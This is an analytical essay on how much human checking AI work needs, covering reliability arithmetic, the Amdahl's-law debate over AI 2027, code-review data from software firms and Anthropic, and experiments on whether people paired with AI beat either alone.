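The effort of checking a long job depends on how far the AI can go before it probably makes a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k steps in a row all succeed with probability p^k. To keep that probability at or above a target R, a person has to check at least once every

k = ln R ÷ ln p

steps, rounded down. With a target of 80%, an AI that is 99% reliable per step can take 22 steps between checks. One that is 99.9% reliable can take 223.

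A job of 10,000 steps therefore needs about 455 checks at 99% reliability and 45 at 99.9%. Doubling the steps doubles the checks in either case, so effort stays proportional to the size of the job, as Liang claims, but the higher reliability cuts the checks needed per step about tenfold.

This conflicts with Liang's remark that the frequency of checks declines "only logarithmically" as AI improves. When errors are rare, k is about 0.22 divided by the error rate, so the number of checks falls in proportion to the error rate. Liang also cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same engineering effort. If that is right, the number of checks falls exponentially with effort, by a factor of ten for each nine.

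Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula and draw a more optimistic conclusion from it. Once a model is already accurate, small improvements per step greatly lengthen the tasks it can finish.

The formula doesn't account for whether the person finds the errors. At 99% reliability, 10,000 steps contain 100 errors on average, and a reviewer with the refund desk's catch rate of 70% misses 30 of them. At 99.9%, there are 10 errors on average and she misses three. Better reliability therefore saves her time and leaves fewer errors in the final result.

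The assumption that every step is equally risky is also questionable. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The models had all the knowledge they needed and no planning to do, and nearly all of them got the first step right. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct through 15 turns less than half the time.

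When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before they answer did not. A firm that uses a model with this weakness should check its output early, because an uncorrected mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

Data on longer tasks also fit the formula imperfectly. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the longest task it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. An agent that completed hour-long tasks half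 the time would reach 80% on tasks of 10 to 15 minutes, where Ord's model predicts 19, so a firm that extrapolated from the 50% figure would have checked the agent's work too rarely.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on, but shows that the success curves can't establish this. Suppose an agent finds some tasks hard and others easy, and its risk is constant within each task. As tasks get longer, it soon fails nearly all the hard ones, while its success on the easy ones falls slowly. The overall curve drops steeply and then flattens, just as it would if risk declined within each task.

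Running the same tasks repeatedly can help separate these explanations, but Zhao's results from METR's data still depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. A firm that wants to let an agent take 200 steps between checks should therefore measure how often the agent gets through 200 steps of that particular work, instead of calculating it from a published average.

### Ways round the limit

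Firms can partly avoid the limit set by human speed by changing which cases need a person or which work has to wait for that person. Each method involves a trade-off.

Contrary to Liang's assumption, a person who checks by sampling does not have to inspect a fixed fraction of the output. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the shop has to check about 750 randomly chosen requests. That number is nearly the same whether the shop handled 100,000 requests or 100 million. At three minutes each, the sample takes less than six reviewer-days. The shop can't correct errors outside the sample, which is acceptable for a $40 refund but much less so for a $2,000 one. A random sample is also likely to miss rare, disastrous errors.

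If software can check the output, human verification doesn't have to grow with the size of the job, although errors that the software can't test for will get through. A person still has to specify what she wants. Liang points out that knowing whether an answer is correct isn't the same as knowing the correct answer, although an AI that can test its own attempts may find it by trying again.

Instructions given in advance let one decision cover many cases. If the refund desk's managers spend an hour writing a rule for late claims, the AI can follow it thousands of times, which saves more human time than speeding up reviews could. But the rule will suit some customers badly, and a mistake in it affects every case it covers, so writing it deserves more care than reviewing individual claims.

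A person who runs jobs in parallel can keep all the checks and use the waiting time for other work. In the ten-hour example with eight approvals, each job takes 5.45 hours but needs only one hour of her time. She could supply the decisions for eight jobs in an eight-hour day, while a single job would take her more than a day if she did all the work herself. Her output rises tenfold, although each job finishes only 1.8 times faster.

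This resembles Gustafson's law, which Liang cites as a counterpoint to Amdahl's. It holds that people with more computing power often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. But running jobs in parallel doesn't help a customer waiting for one particular answer, or a firm with only one job to do.

They also spread the person's attention more thinly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker with limited time who chooses how much effort to give each project. More effort makes a project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A better AI lets her spend less time on each project and achieve more in total, provided she judges its ability correctly. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range a better AI reduces her total output. The model doesn't establish how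 common this is, but it gives a reason to count successful jobs instead of jobs started.

### The dispute over AI research

The largest claims about speed concern AI systems that do AI research. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, describes how AI might speed up its own development. By its median estimates, researchers without AI help or more computing power would need well over a century to build artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The forecast shortens this to a few years by assuming that AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 once it can do all the coding, by 25 once it can do the best researcher's job, and later by 250 and 2,000.

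In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objected that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the research. By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speedup requires that less than 4% of the work stays at human speed. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is 0.05%, or a little over a minute in a 40-hour week.

The forecast had already addressed this objection. Suppose researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI doesn't speed that up. If AI chooses much better experiments, the researchers need fewer of them, and progress could still more than double. Amdahl's law applies only if the slow steps stay the same, and better judgement makes some of them unnecessary. Newman replied that AI research includes many different activities, such as collecting data and designing evaluations, and better choices in one can't compensate for all the others.

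A reader of the post argued that the law limits human researchers too, so the century-long estimate already includes the activities people are slowest at, and an AI might be especially good at those. Newman answered that being good at some activities doesn't remove the limit set by others. If AI gave no help with activities that make up 1% of the work, research could speed up at most 100 times. This is correct, but "no help" is a strong condition. An AI no better than a person at those activities would still speed them up 30 times if it worked 30 times faster.

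Much of the disagreement was about definitions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that *AI 2027*'s "superhuman AI researcher" has to outperform people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work, so by definition no human bottleneck remains. In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but added that such a capable AI might take longer to build than he had assumed. Until it exists, people still have to do whatever AI can't, so the argument about human speed is now about how long the milestones will take to reach.

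Nobody in the exchange could say how large the serial fraction is. Newman knew of no public list of all the activities that go into producing a better AI model. Lifland pointed to a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, but Newman thought it covered mainly the design, running and analysis of experiments. Even a complete record of researchers' time would show only how long they spend on each activity, which may be much longer than the activity requires, as when an hour-long meeting could have been finished in ten minutes.

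The forecast depends largely on the size of this fraction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang finds this consistent with Amdahl's law if about 10% of scientific work is serial insight, which would limit the speedup to tenfold and make the minimum ten years. The minimum would be five years if the fraction were 5%, and twenty if it were 20%. Liang offers no measurement to support 10% over 5% or 20%.

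## Evidence from software and research: where human attention became the limit

Newman and Lifland had few measurements. Software firms have more, because programmers' tools record who took nearly every step of the work and when, so researchers can see whether work piles up waiting for people. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a commit. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request to ask colleagues to inspect the changes before anyone merges them into the shared code. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert it to restore the earlier version.

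### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own staff by Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. The study's best-known figure is that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Fortune). The figure covers interactive sessions, in which an employee and an agent take turns.

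Suppose such a session lasts an hour, with the agent working for 12 minutes and waiting for 48. If the agent worked twice as fast, the session would shorten to 54 minutes, compared with 36 if the person answered twice as fast. The faster agent would also be idle for 89% of the session, up from 80%.

The share of waiting that is avoidable depends on what counts as waiting. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study compares agents' hours with people's by assuming a 40-hour week for each person and adding up the running time of agents and the subagents they start. It leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. The article mentions this cut-off only for the comparison of hours and doesn't connect it with the 80%.

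Counting nights could raise the idle share a lot. An agent that works for one hour, waits for one hour during the day and then waits 14 hours overnight is idle 94% of the time, compared with 50% if the night is excluded. Unless the study excludes nights and weekends, the 80% figure overstates how long agents wait for someone who is at work.

By August, the agents that individual employees directed were running six hours for each hour the employees worked, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. This ratio doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do. The study counts subagents separately, so an employee who runs six of them for an hour adds six agent hours. The ratio also assumes a 40-hour week, and would fall to four if staff worked 60 hours.

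Output counts also rose, though unevenly. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports increases of 5.1 times in commits per engineer, 3.1 times in contracts per legal worker and 1.7 times in deals per salesperson from the end of 2025 to mid-2026. Deals may have risen least because a customer still has to agree to each one.

In the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a good objection. In the previous section's job with eight approvals, the AI is idle for 92% of the time, yet a person who runs eight such jobs in parallel still gets ten times as much done. Firms generally pay for a model by the text it processes, so a waiting agent costs them little. Waiting matters if it delays a result that somebody needs, which the idle share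 doesn't measure.

Hochstein nevertheless accepts that people are the bottleneck, and other parts of the study support this better than the idle share does. The study estimated how long an employee would need, at 250 words a minute, to read everything her agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours, so engineers can't read it all. They presumably don't need to, since an agent's output includes failed attempts and intermediate steps, but somebody has to decide which parts to read.

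The agents give little help in deciding which requests matter. One engineer compared them to children, one of whom asks for help opening a juice box as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. A person who can't tell which requests matter has to look at all of them.

Employees also spend a growing share of their interactive sessions organising agents, for example by writing instructions for several agents or checking their results. This "meta-work" rose from 10% of sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein notes that it reached 29% in the infrastructure group. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. However, larger companies tend to hold more meetings, and NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that Anthropic tripled in size that year.

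Anthropic sells the product whose effects it measured, and two of the four authors work there. The records are still better evidence than the company had before. Anthropic (2025) relied more on self-reports, using a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews as well as usage data. The new study followed the same employees before and after they took up coding agents and found that output increased. But employees chose when to start, and those with ambitious projects had more reason to, so the rise in commits can't be attributed to the agents alone.

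### Twice as many pull requests

An outside study of another company shows more clearly what happens to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit how much they could spend on the tools.

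It reached the target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces.

AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide changes that month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept growing as she used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026.

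Even that figure is uncertain. Developers who produced more code also accumulated more experience with AI, so their higher output may explain some of the apparent gain from experience. Estimates of the average effect of starting to use AI range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one of the estimates could be due to chance.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, so a firm with older code and a tighter budget would probably gain less.

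### How review kept up

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, because it also had more people writing code. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the pull requests were longer.

| | Start of comparison | End of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
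| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| The authors or their colleagues merged it | 91% | 85% |

These are shares of a total that tripled, so they don't show how much work the reviewers took on. If the shares and the growth in volume refer to roughly the same period, the number of pull requests that drew a reviewer's comment grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 0.21 ÷ 0.39), close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

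Careful review therefore didn't speed up when the AI did. The company kept its pace by having software review most of the code and, towards the end of the period, approve some changes automatically. This removed the previous section's premise that the work has to wait for a person. Where work still waited, delays grew, and the queue for reviews with comments never returned to its earlier speed.

An approval without comment may come from approval fatigue or from a reviewer who read the code and found nothing wrong, and the two look the same in the records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines merged pull requests from 2024 to 2026 and finds that reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell from about four in early 2024. This decline is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may have become less careful, but the rate would also fall if they left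 the same number of comments on longer changes.

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. This estimate compares pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusts for size. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones but didn't send them back more often. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work that got the label.

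Studies of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and propose changes to, indicate the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. It suggests this may be because agents' changes are narrower and so easier to assess. If so, AI code could take longer to review than human code of the same size and still merge sooner on average, because people give agents simpler jobs.

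Another reason for quick merging is that many pull requests get no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merged almost nothing without review. The results may differ partly because the second paper calculates a rate for each project before combining the rates, which keeps a few very large projects from dominating the result.

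*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also reports that, among projects that merge some pull requests unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 41% of their changes that tidy existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. These projects seem to reserve review for changes they consider risky, which is consistent with the cost rule. Still, a faulty test can let later errors through, so skipping review of tests may be riskier than it looks.

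### More code, but few more releases

A merged change is useful only if it reaches a product people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common. The May 2026 version gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

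| What the researchers counted | After adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the numbered versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. Diario TI reports that a September revision, covering more than 500,000 developers, raised the estimated increase in commits to 240% and left the increase in releases at 30%. The revision put the increase in projects at 80%.

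Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for people to review pull requests and launch products. They put the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra human effort.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose that code and human effort matter equally at one stage and that people's effort stays fixed. With the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25, output Y depends on code X and effort H as

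Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, so does output (Y). Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the first term then disappears and human effort sets the limit. The equal weights are invented for this example, but any positive weight on human effort leads to a similar ceiling.

However, the estimate doesn't prove that people cause the gap. Demirer and colleagues obtained the elasticity by fitting their model to the shrinking gains. They didn't time reviewers or observe what was delaying the unfinished work. The model would still produce a low elasticity if something else held back releases.

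Code review can't explain all of the shrinkage, because most of it happens before any colleague has to look at the code. Lines of code rose 17-fold, but commits rose less than threefold. AI may write more lines for the same change, or developers may discard much of what it writes. The programmer's own attention could also be a limit, because she has to decide what to keep.

The later fall, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, has several possible causes besides review. A team that releases monthly may put more changes into each release without releasing more often. Code may also ship months after it is written, and some teams may not need more releases.

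Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of weak demand. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. A growing share of apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have discovered them, and faster review would not have fixed either problem.

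The company in He and colleagues' study let more code bypass human review, and merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled. This suggests that review can limit how fast code is merged. But the study didn't measure whether customers received twice as much useful software, so it can't show that removing the wait for reviewers also removes the limit on what a firm delivers.

### Why AI can make people slower

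Large gains in commits and pull requests are hard to reconcile with METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. The trial assigned AI use at random, so keener or more productive developers couldn't distort the comparison by choosing to use the tools. This makes it stronger causal evidence than the studies of GitHub or of a single company. However, it tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how the same developers would work with current ones.

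He and colleagues suggest that their results may be consistent with METR's. The developers in METR's trial worked on mature projects, and AI helped least with older code at the company He and colleagues studied. A short trial also misses the gains that come with months of use. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has followed developers long enough to confirm it.

How much of the work a person hands over may also matter. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, a 2025 comparison of human and agent workflows, found that people worked 24.3% faster when they gave AI single steps and 17.7% slower when they gave it whole tasks, possibly because someone who hands over a step already understands the work around it, while someone who hands over a whole task has to work out what the AI did before correcting it. People may also hand over whole tasks because they don't know how to do them, in which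 case they would be slow even without AI.

If reconstruction is the reason, an agent that can complete longer tasks will save its user time only when she can check its work without retracing every step, or when software can check it for her.

### AI research under supervision

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude "leads" 26% of it, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, AI does at least large parts under close human direction. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous on any part it measured.

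These percentages show how widely researchers use AI, but not the serial fraction. A person might supervise a task by glancing at it once a day or by answering questions every ten minutes. Both would count as work that Claude leads, but the second would keep the work much closer to human speed. The 90% is ambiguous in the same way, since "close human direction" may take a researcher five minutes or most of the day.

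Anthropic has proposed more useful measurements, including how much agent activity people or systems monitor and how long it takes to be reviewed. If laboratories published these along with the time each task took from start to finish, outsiders could begin to estimate how much faster research would go with less human involvement. They would also need to know which tasks held up the rest of the research, because taking a week to approve an experiment that no other work depends on causes very little delay overall.

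### Did slow review protect quality?

Human review declined at He and colleagues' company, but the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* similarly reports no difference between code from agents and code from people on several measures of later correction or deletion.

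The revert rate can't establish that slow human review had provided very little protection, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a reviewer who writes a comment catches 70% of bad changes, like the reviewers at the refund desk, and one who approves silently catches none. When 39% of pull requests drew comments, 73% of bad changes would have got through (1 − 0.39 × 0.7). With comments on 21%, the figure would be 85%.

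The share of all pull requests that are bad would therefore rise by only 17%, even though commented reviews had nearly halved as a share of the total. If AI also made 15% fewer bad changes than people did, or automated review caught as many bad changes as people had stopped catching, the share would stay flat. Under these assumptions, the revert rate could stay the same even if human review was valuable.

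The company may also have stopped reviewing the changes that least needed it. If so, the steady revert rate would show that its managers chose those changes well, but it would be no reason to stop reviewing the rest.

Reverts are a narrow measure of quality. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a defect and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy, and defects may take longer to surface when fewer people read the code. A customer may report a fault months later, when other code depends on the change and the team has to repair it instead of reverting it. He and colleagues had no data on such faults or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

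Less reassuringly, He and colleagues report that bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones that AI had introduced, and the company's records don't separate the two. Some of the other research they cite finds that AI-written code leaves projects more complex, but one controlled experiment found that later developers had no more trouble maintaining it.

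Programmers who review a colleague's change also learn how a part of the system works, and they may have to repair that part one day. If nobody reads a change that AI wrote, the firm may have no employee who understands it. This becomes a problem only when something breaks that the AI can't fix.

The evidence is therefore good enough to reject the claim that cutting human review quickly leads to a large rise in reverted code, at least at a well-funded company that uses automated review instead. It doesn't show how many serious faults a firm's reviewers prevent. To measure that, the firm could choose at random which low-risk changes a person reviews, then compare the faults in both groups over several months. For high-risk changes, where skipping review could do serious damage, it could plant known errors in a test copy of the code and count how many the reviewers find.

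## Test whether a person improves the result

The cost rule for reviews includes the harm a reviewer does by overruling the AI when it is right. This harm matters more as the AI improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more chances to overrule a correct decision.

If the refund desk's reviewers examined every ordinary request, they would correct 1.4 decisions in 100 (0.7 × 2%). If they also reversed about 1.4% of the AI's correct decisions, they would cancel that gain, and the shop would be paying for review without reducing errors. If the AI erred only 0.2% of the time, reversing about one correct decision in 700 would be enough to cancel the gain.

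Adding a person to an AI system can make the result worse or better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone got 73% right, people alone got 55%, and people with the AI's advice got 69%. The experimenters used the same set-up for identifying birds in photographs. The AI alone again got 73% right, but people alone got 81%, and the two together got 90%.

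The bird result is an example of complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

### The three-way test

A firm can find out which kind of task it has by testing the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same cases. It then scores all three against answers that neither the person nor the AI has seen.

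The test has to measure the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. If the experimenters had left out the AI working alone, the hotel-review tool would have looked helpful. A firm that doesn't measure how its staff perform alone can't tell whether the AI's advice is making them worse.

The correct answers have to come from an independent source. For a large refund, the shop could wait for the courier's investigation, or ask senior clerks to collect more evidence than the reviewers had. The clerks shouldn't know what the AI or the reviewers decided, because that might bias them towards the same answer.

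A reviewer who judges the same request twice may also remember it. To deal with this in part of their experiment on radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, left at least two weeks before anyone saw the same patient again. A shop with many reviewers can more simply give each request to two of them, choosing at random which one sees the AI's decision.

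The number of cases needed depends on how often the reviewer changes the result. Cases that the AI gets right both with and without her don't help the shop choose, and neither do cases that come out wrong both times. If she corrects a share u of all cases and spoils a share w, the shop needs roughly

n = 8 × (u + w)/(u − w)²

cases. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For large requests, u is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%.

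| Share of correct decisions that reviewers spoil | Net improvement in accuracy | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | about 230 |
| 1% | 2.6 points | about 550 |
| 2% | 1.6 points | about 1,700 |

The desk receives 100 large requests a day, so it could collect even the largest of these samples in 17 days. Much smaller differences would take far longer to detect, but the shop can ignore them. A review costs $10 and an error $2,000, so reviewers must improve accuracy by at least half a percentage point to cover their cost.

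Small samples can be nearly useless when the AI makes few errors. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, some published experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 distinct cases. If the AI gets 5% of requests wrong, a sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing no errors for the reviewer to catch. The shop should also test several reviewers, because one careful clerk's results are a poor guide to how the others will perform.

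### How such tests mislead

The shop should draw requests at random and keep those whose correct answers are hard to establish. Requests with easily established answers are often the ones everyone gets right, so a test limited to them will show little difference between the arrangements, even if reviewers are valuable in disputed cases. Adding extra known AI errors to the sample would save time, but reviewers may check more carefully when they find an error in every third request than when they find one in twenty.

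People may also check more carefully when they know somebody is scoring them. The shop can reduce this effect by mixing test cases into ordinary work, although a short test can't show whether attention will decline over several months. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't hide their experiment from the radiologists, but they found no discernible difference in accuracy between the participants and the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference either.

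A test result can also go out of date when the AI changes. The reviewers in the last row of the table spoil 2% of correct decisions but still improve accuracy by 1.6 points. If a new model halves the error rate on large requests to 2.5%, reviewers who work just as well as before will correct 1.75 decisions in 100 and spoil 1.95, lowering accuracy by 0.2 points.

The shop should also score the three arrangements by the financial losses and harm their errors would cause. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents rare but very damaging errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

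### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put the results on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

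Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
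| Experiments behind the comparison with the better of the two | 106 | 54 |

The last row is a reason for caution about the rest of the research, because only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured how well the AI did by itself. The others can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people improved the AI's results.

The larger loss in 2026 doesn't establish that collaboration has become worse. The margins of error overlap, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 when the researchers exclude eight unusual experiments. Both analyses also compare the pair with either the person or the AI alone, whichever scored better in the same experiment, so a lucky score by either raises the baseline.

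AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, including searching for papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, so systematic mistakes could remain. But the 2026 analysis agrees with the 2024 one, for which people did this work, so such mistakes are less likely to have produced the main result.

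The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In 2024, pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks that required choosing from fixed options, and gained 0.19 on tasks that required people to create something. The gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether the person or the AI was stronger made a bigger difference. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. This may partly explain the gap between deciding and creating, because in the 2026 analysis the AI outperformed people by more at deciding than at creating, where the two were about equal.

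How the person and the AI share the work may matter too. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In 2026, pairs that divided the work did better than those that didn't, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such experiments may also have differed in other ways. Dividing the work is still worth testing, especially if one part clearly suits the AI and another the person.

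### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

A person and an AI can both be competent and still combine their knowledge badly. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Each worked with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but did not use clinical histories. The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

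The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists'.

Gains and losses cancelled out on average. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a disease a very low probability, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those already confident that a patient was healthy.

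Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

The first mistake can't by itself make a decision worse. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight adjusts her judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so any change she makes to her decision is correct. The second mistake can lead her to abandon a correct decision, because she overestimates how much she has learned from the AI.

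The researchers calculated that a hospital should leave most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This conclusion depends on the people and the system they tested. The algorithm dates from 2019. If an algorithm also read the clinical history, radiologists would have less information to add.

The specialists' consensus is also an imperfect standard. The specialists had seen the clinical history, which may have made radiologists with the same history more likely to agree with them. The main results held when the researchers used other standards, including one built from other participants' answers. But all of these standards measure agreement between radiologists, while screening trials can also follow patients to see which diseases appear later.

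### Counting the same evidence twice

The second mistake can be very large. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that she has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag her from independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

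But if the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, because both react to the same shadow on the X-ray, its agreement adds no information and the chance remains 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation will wrongly put the chance at 83%.

Amin and colleagues model this mistake with a person who wants to estimate a quantity, such as the cost of repairing a damaged table. Each source of information has a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a higher number is better. The precision is t0 for what everyone knows beforehand, tH for the person's evidence and tA for the AI's. The overlap, k, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

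The person averages the three sources, weighting each by its precision. This would be the best method if the evidence didn't overlap. With T = t0 + tH + tA, the average squared errors are

- 1/(t0 + tH) for the person alone
- 1/(t0 + tA) for the AI alone
- 1/T + 2k·tA/T² for the two together

The term with k is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the last two expressions and simplifying shows that the AI alone beats the pair when

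2k·tA·(t0 + tA) > tH·(t0 + tH + tA)

The table uses t0 = 1 and tH = 4.

| Overlap (k) | AI's precision (tA) | Error, person alone | Error, AI alone | Error, pair | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.184 | Pair |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.160 | Pair |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.132 | AI alone |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.216 | Person alone |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.198 | AI alone |

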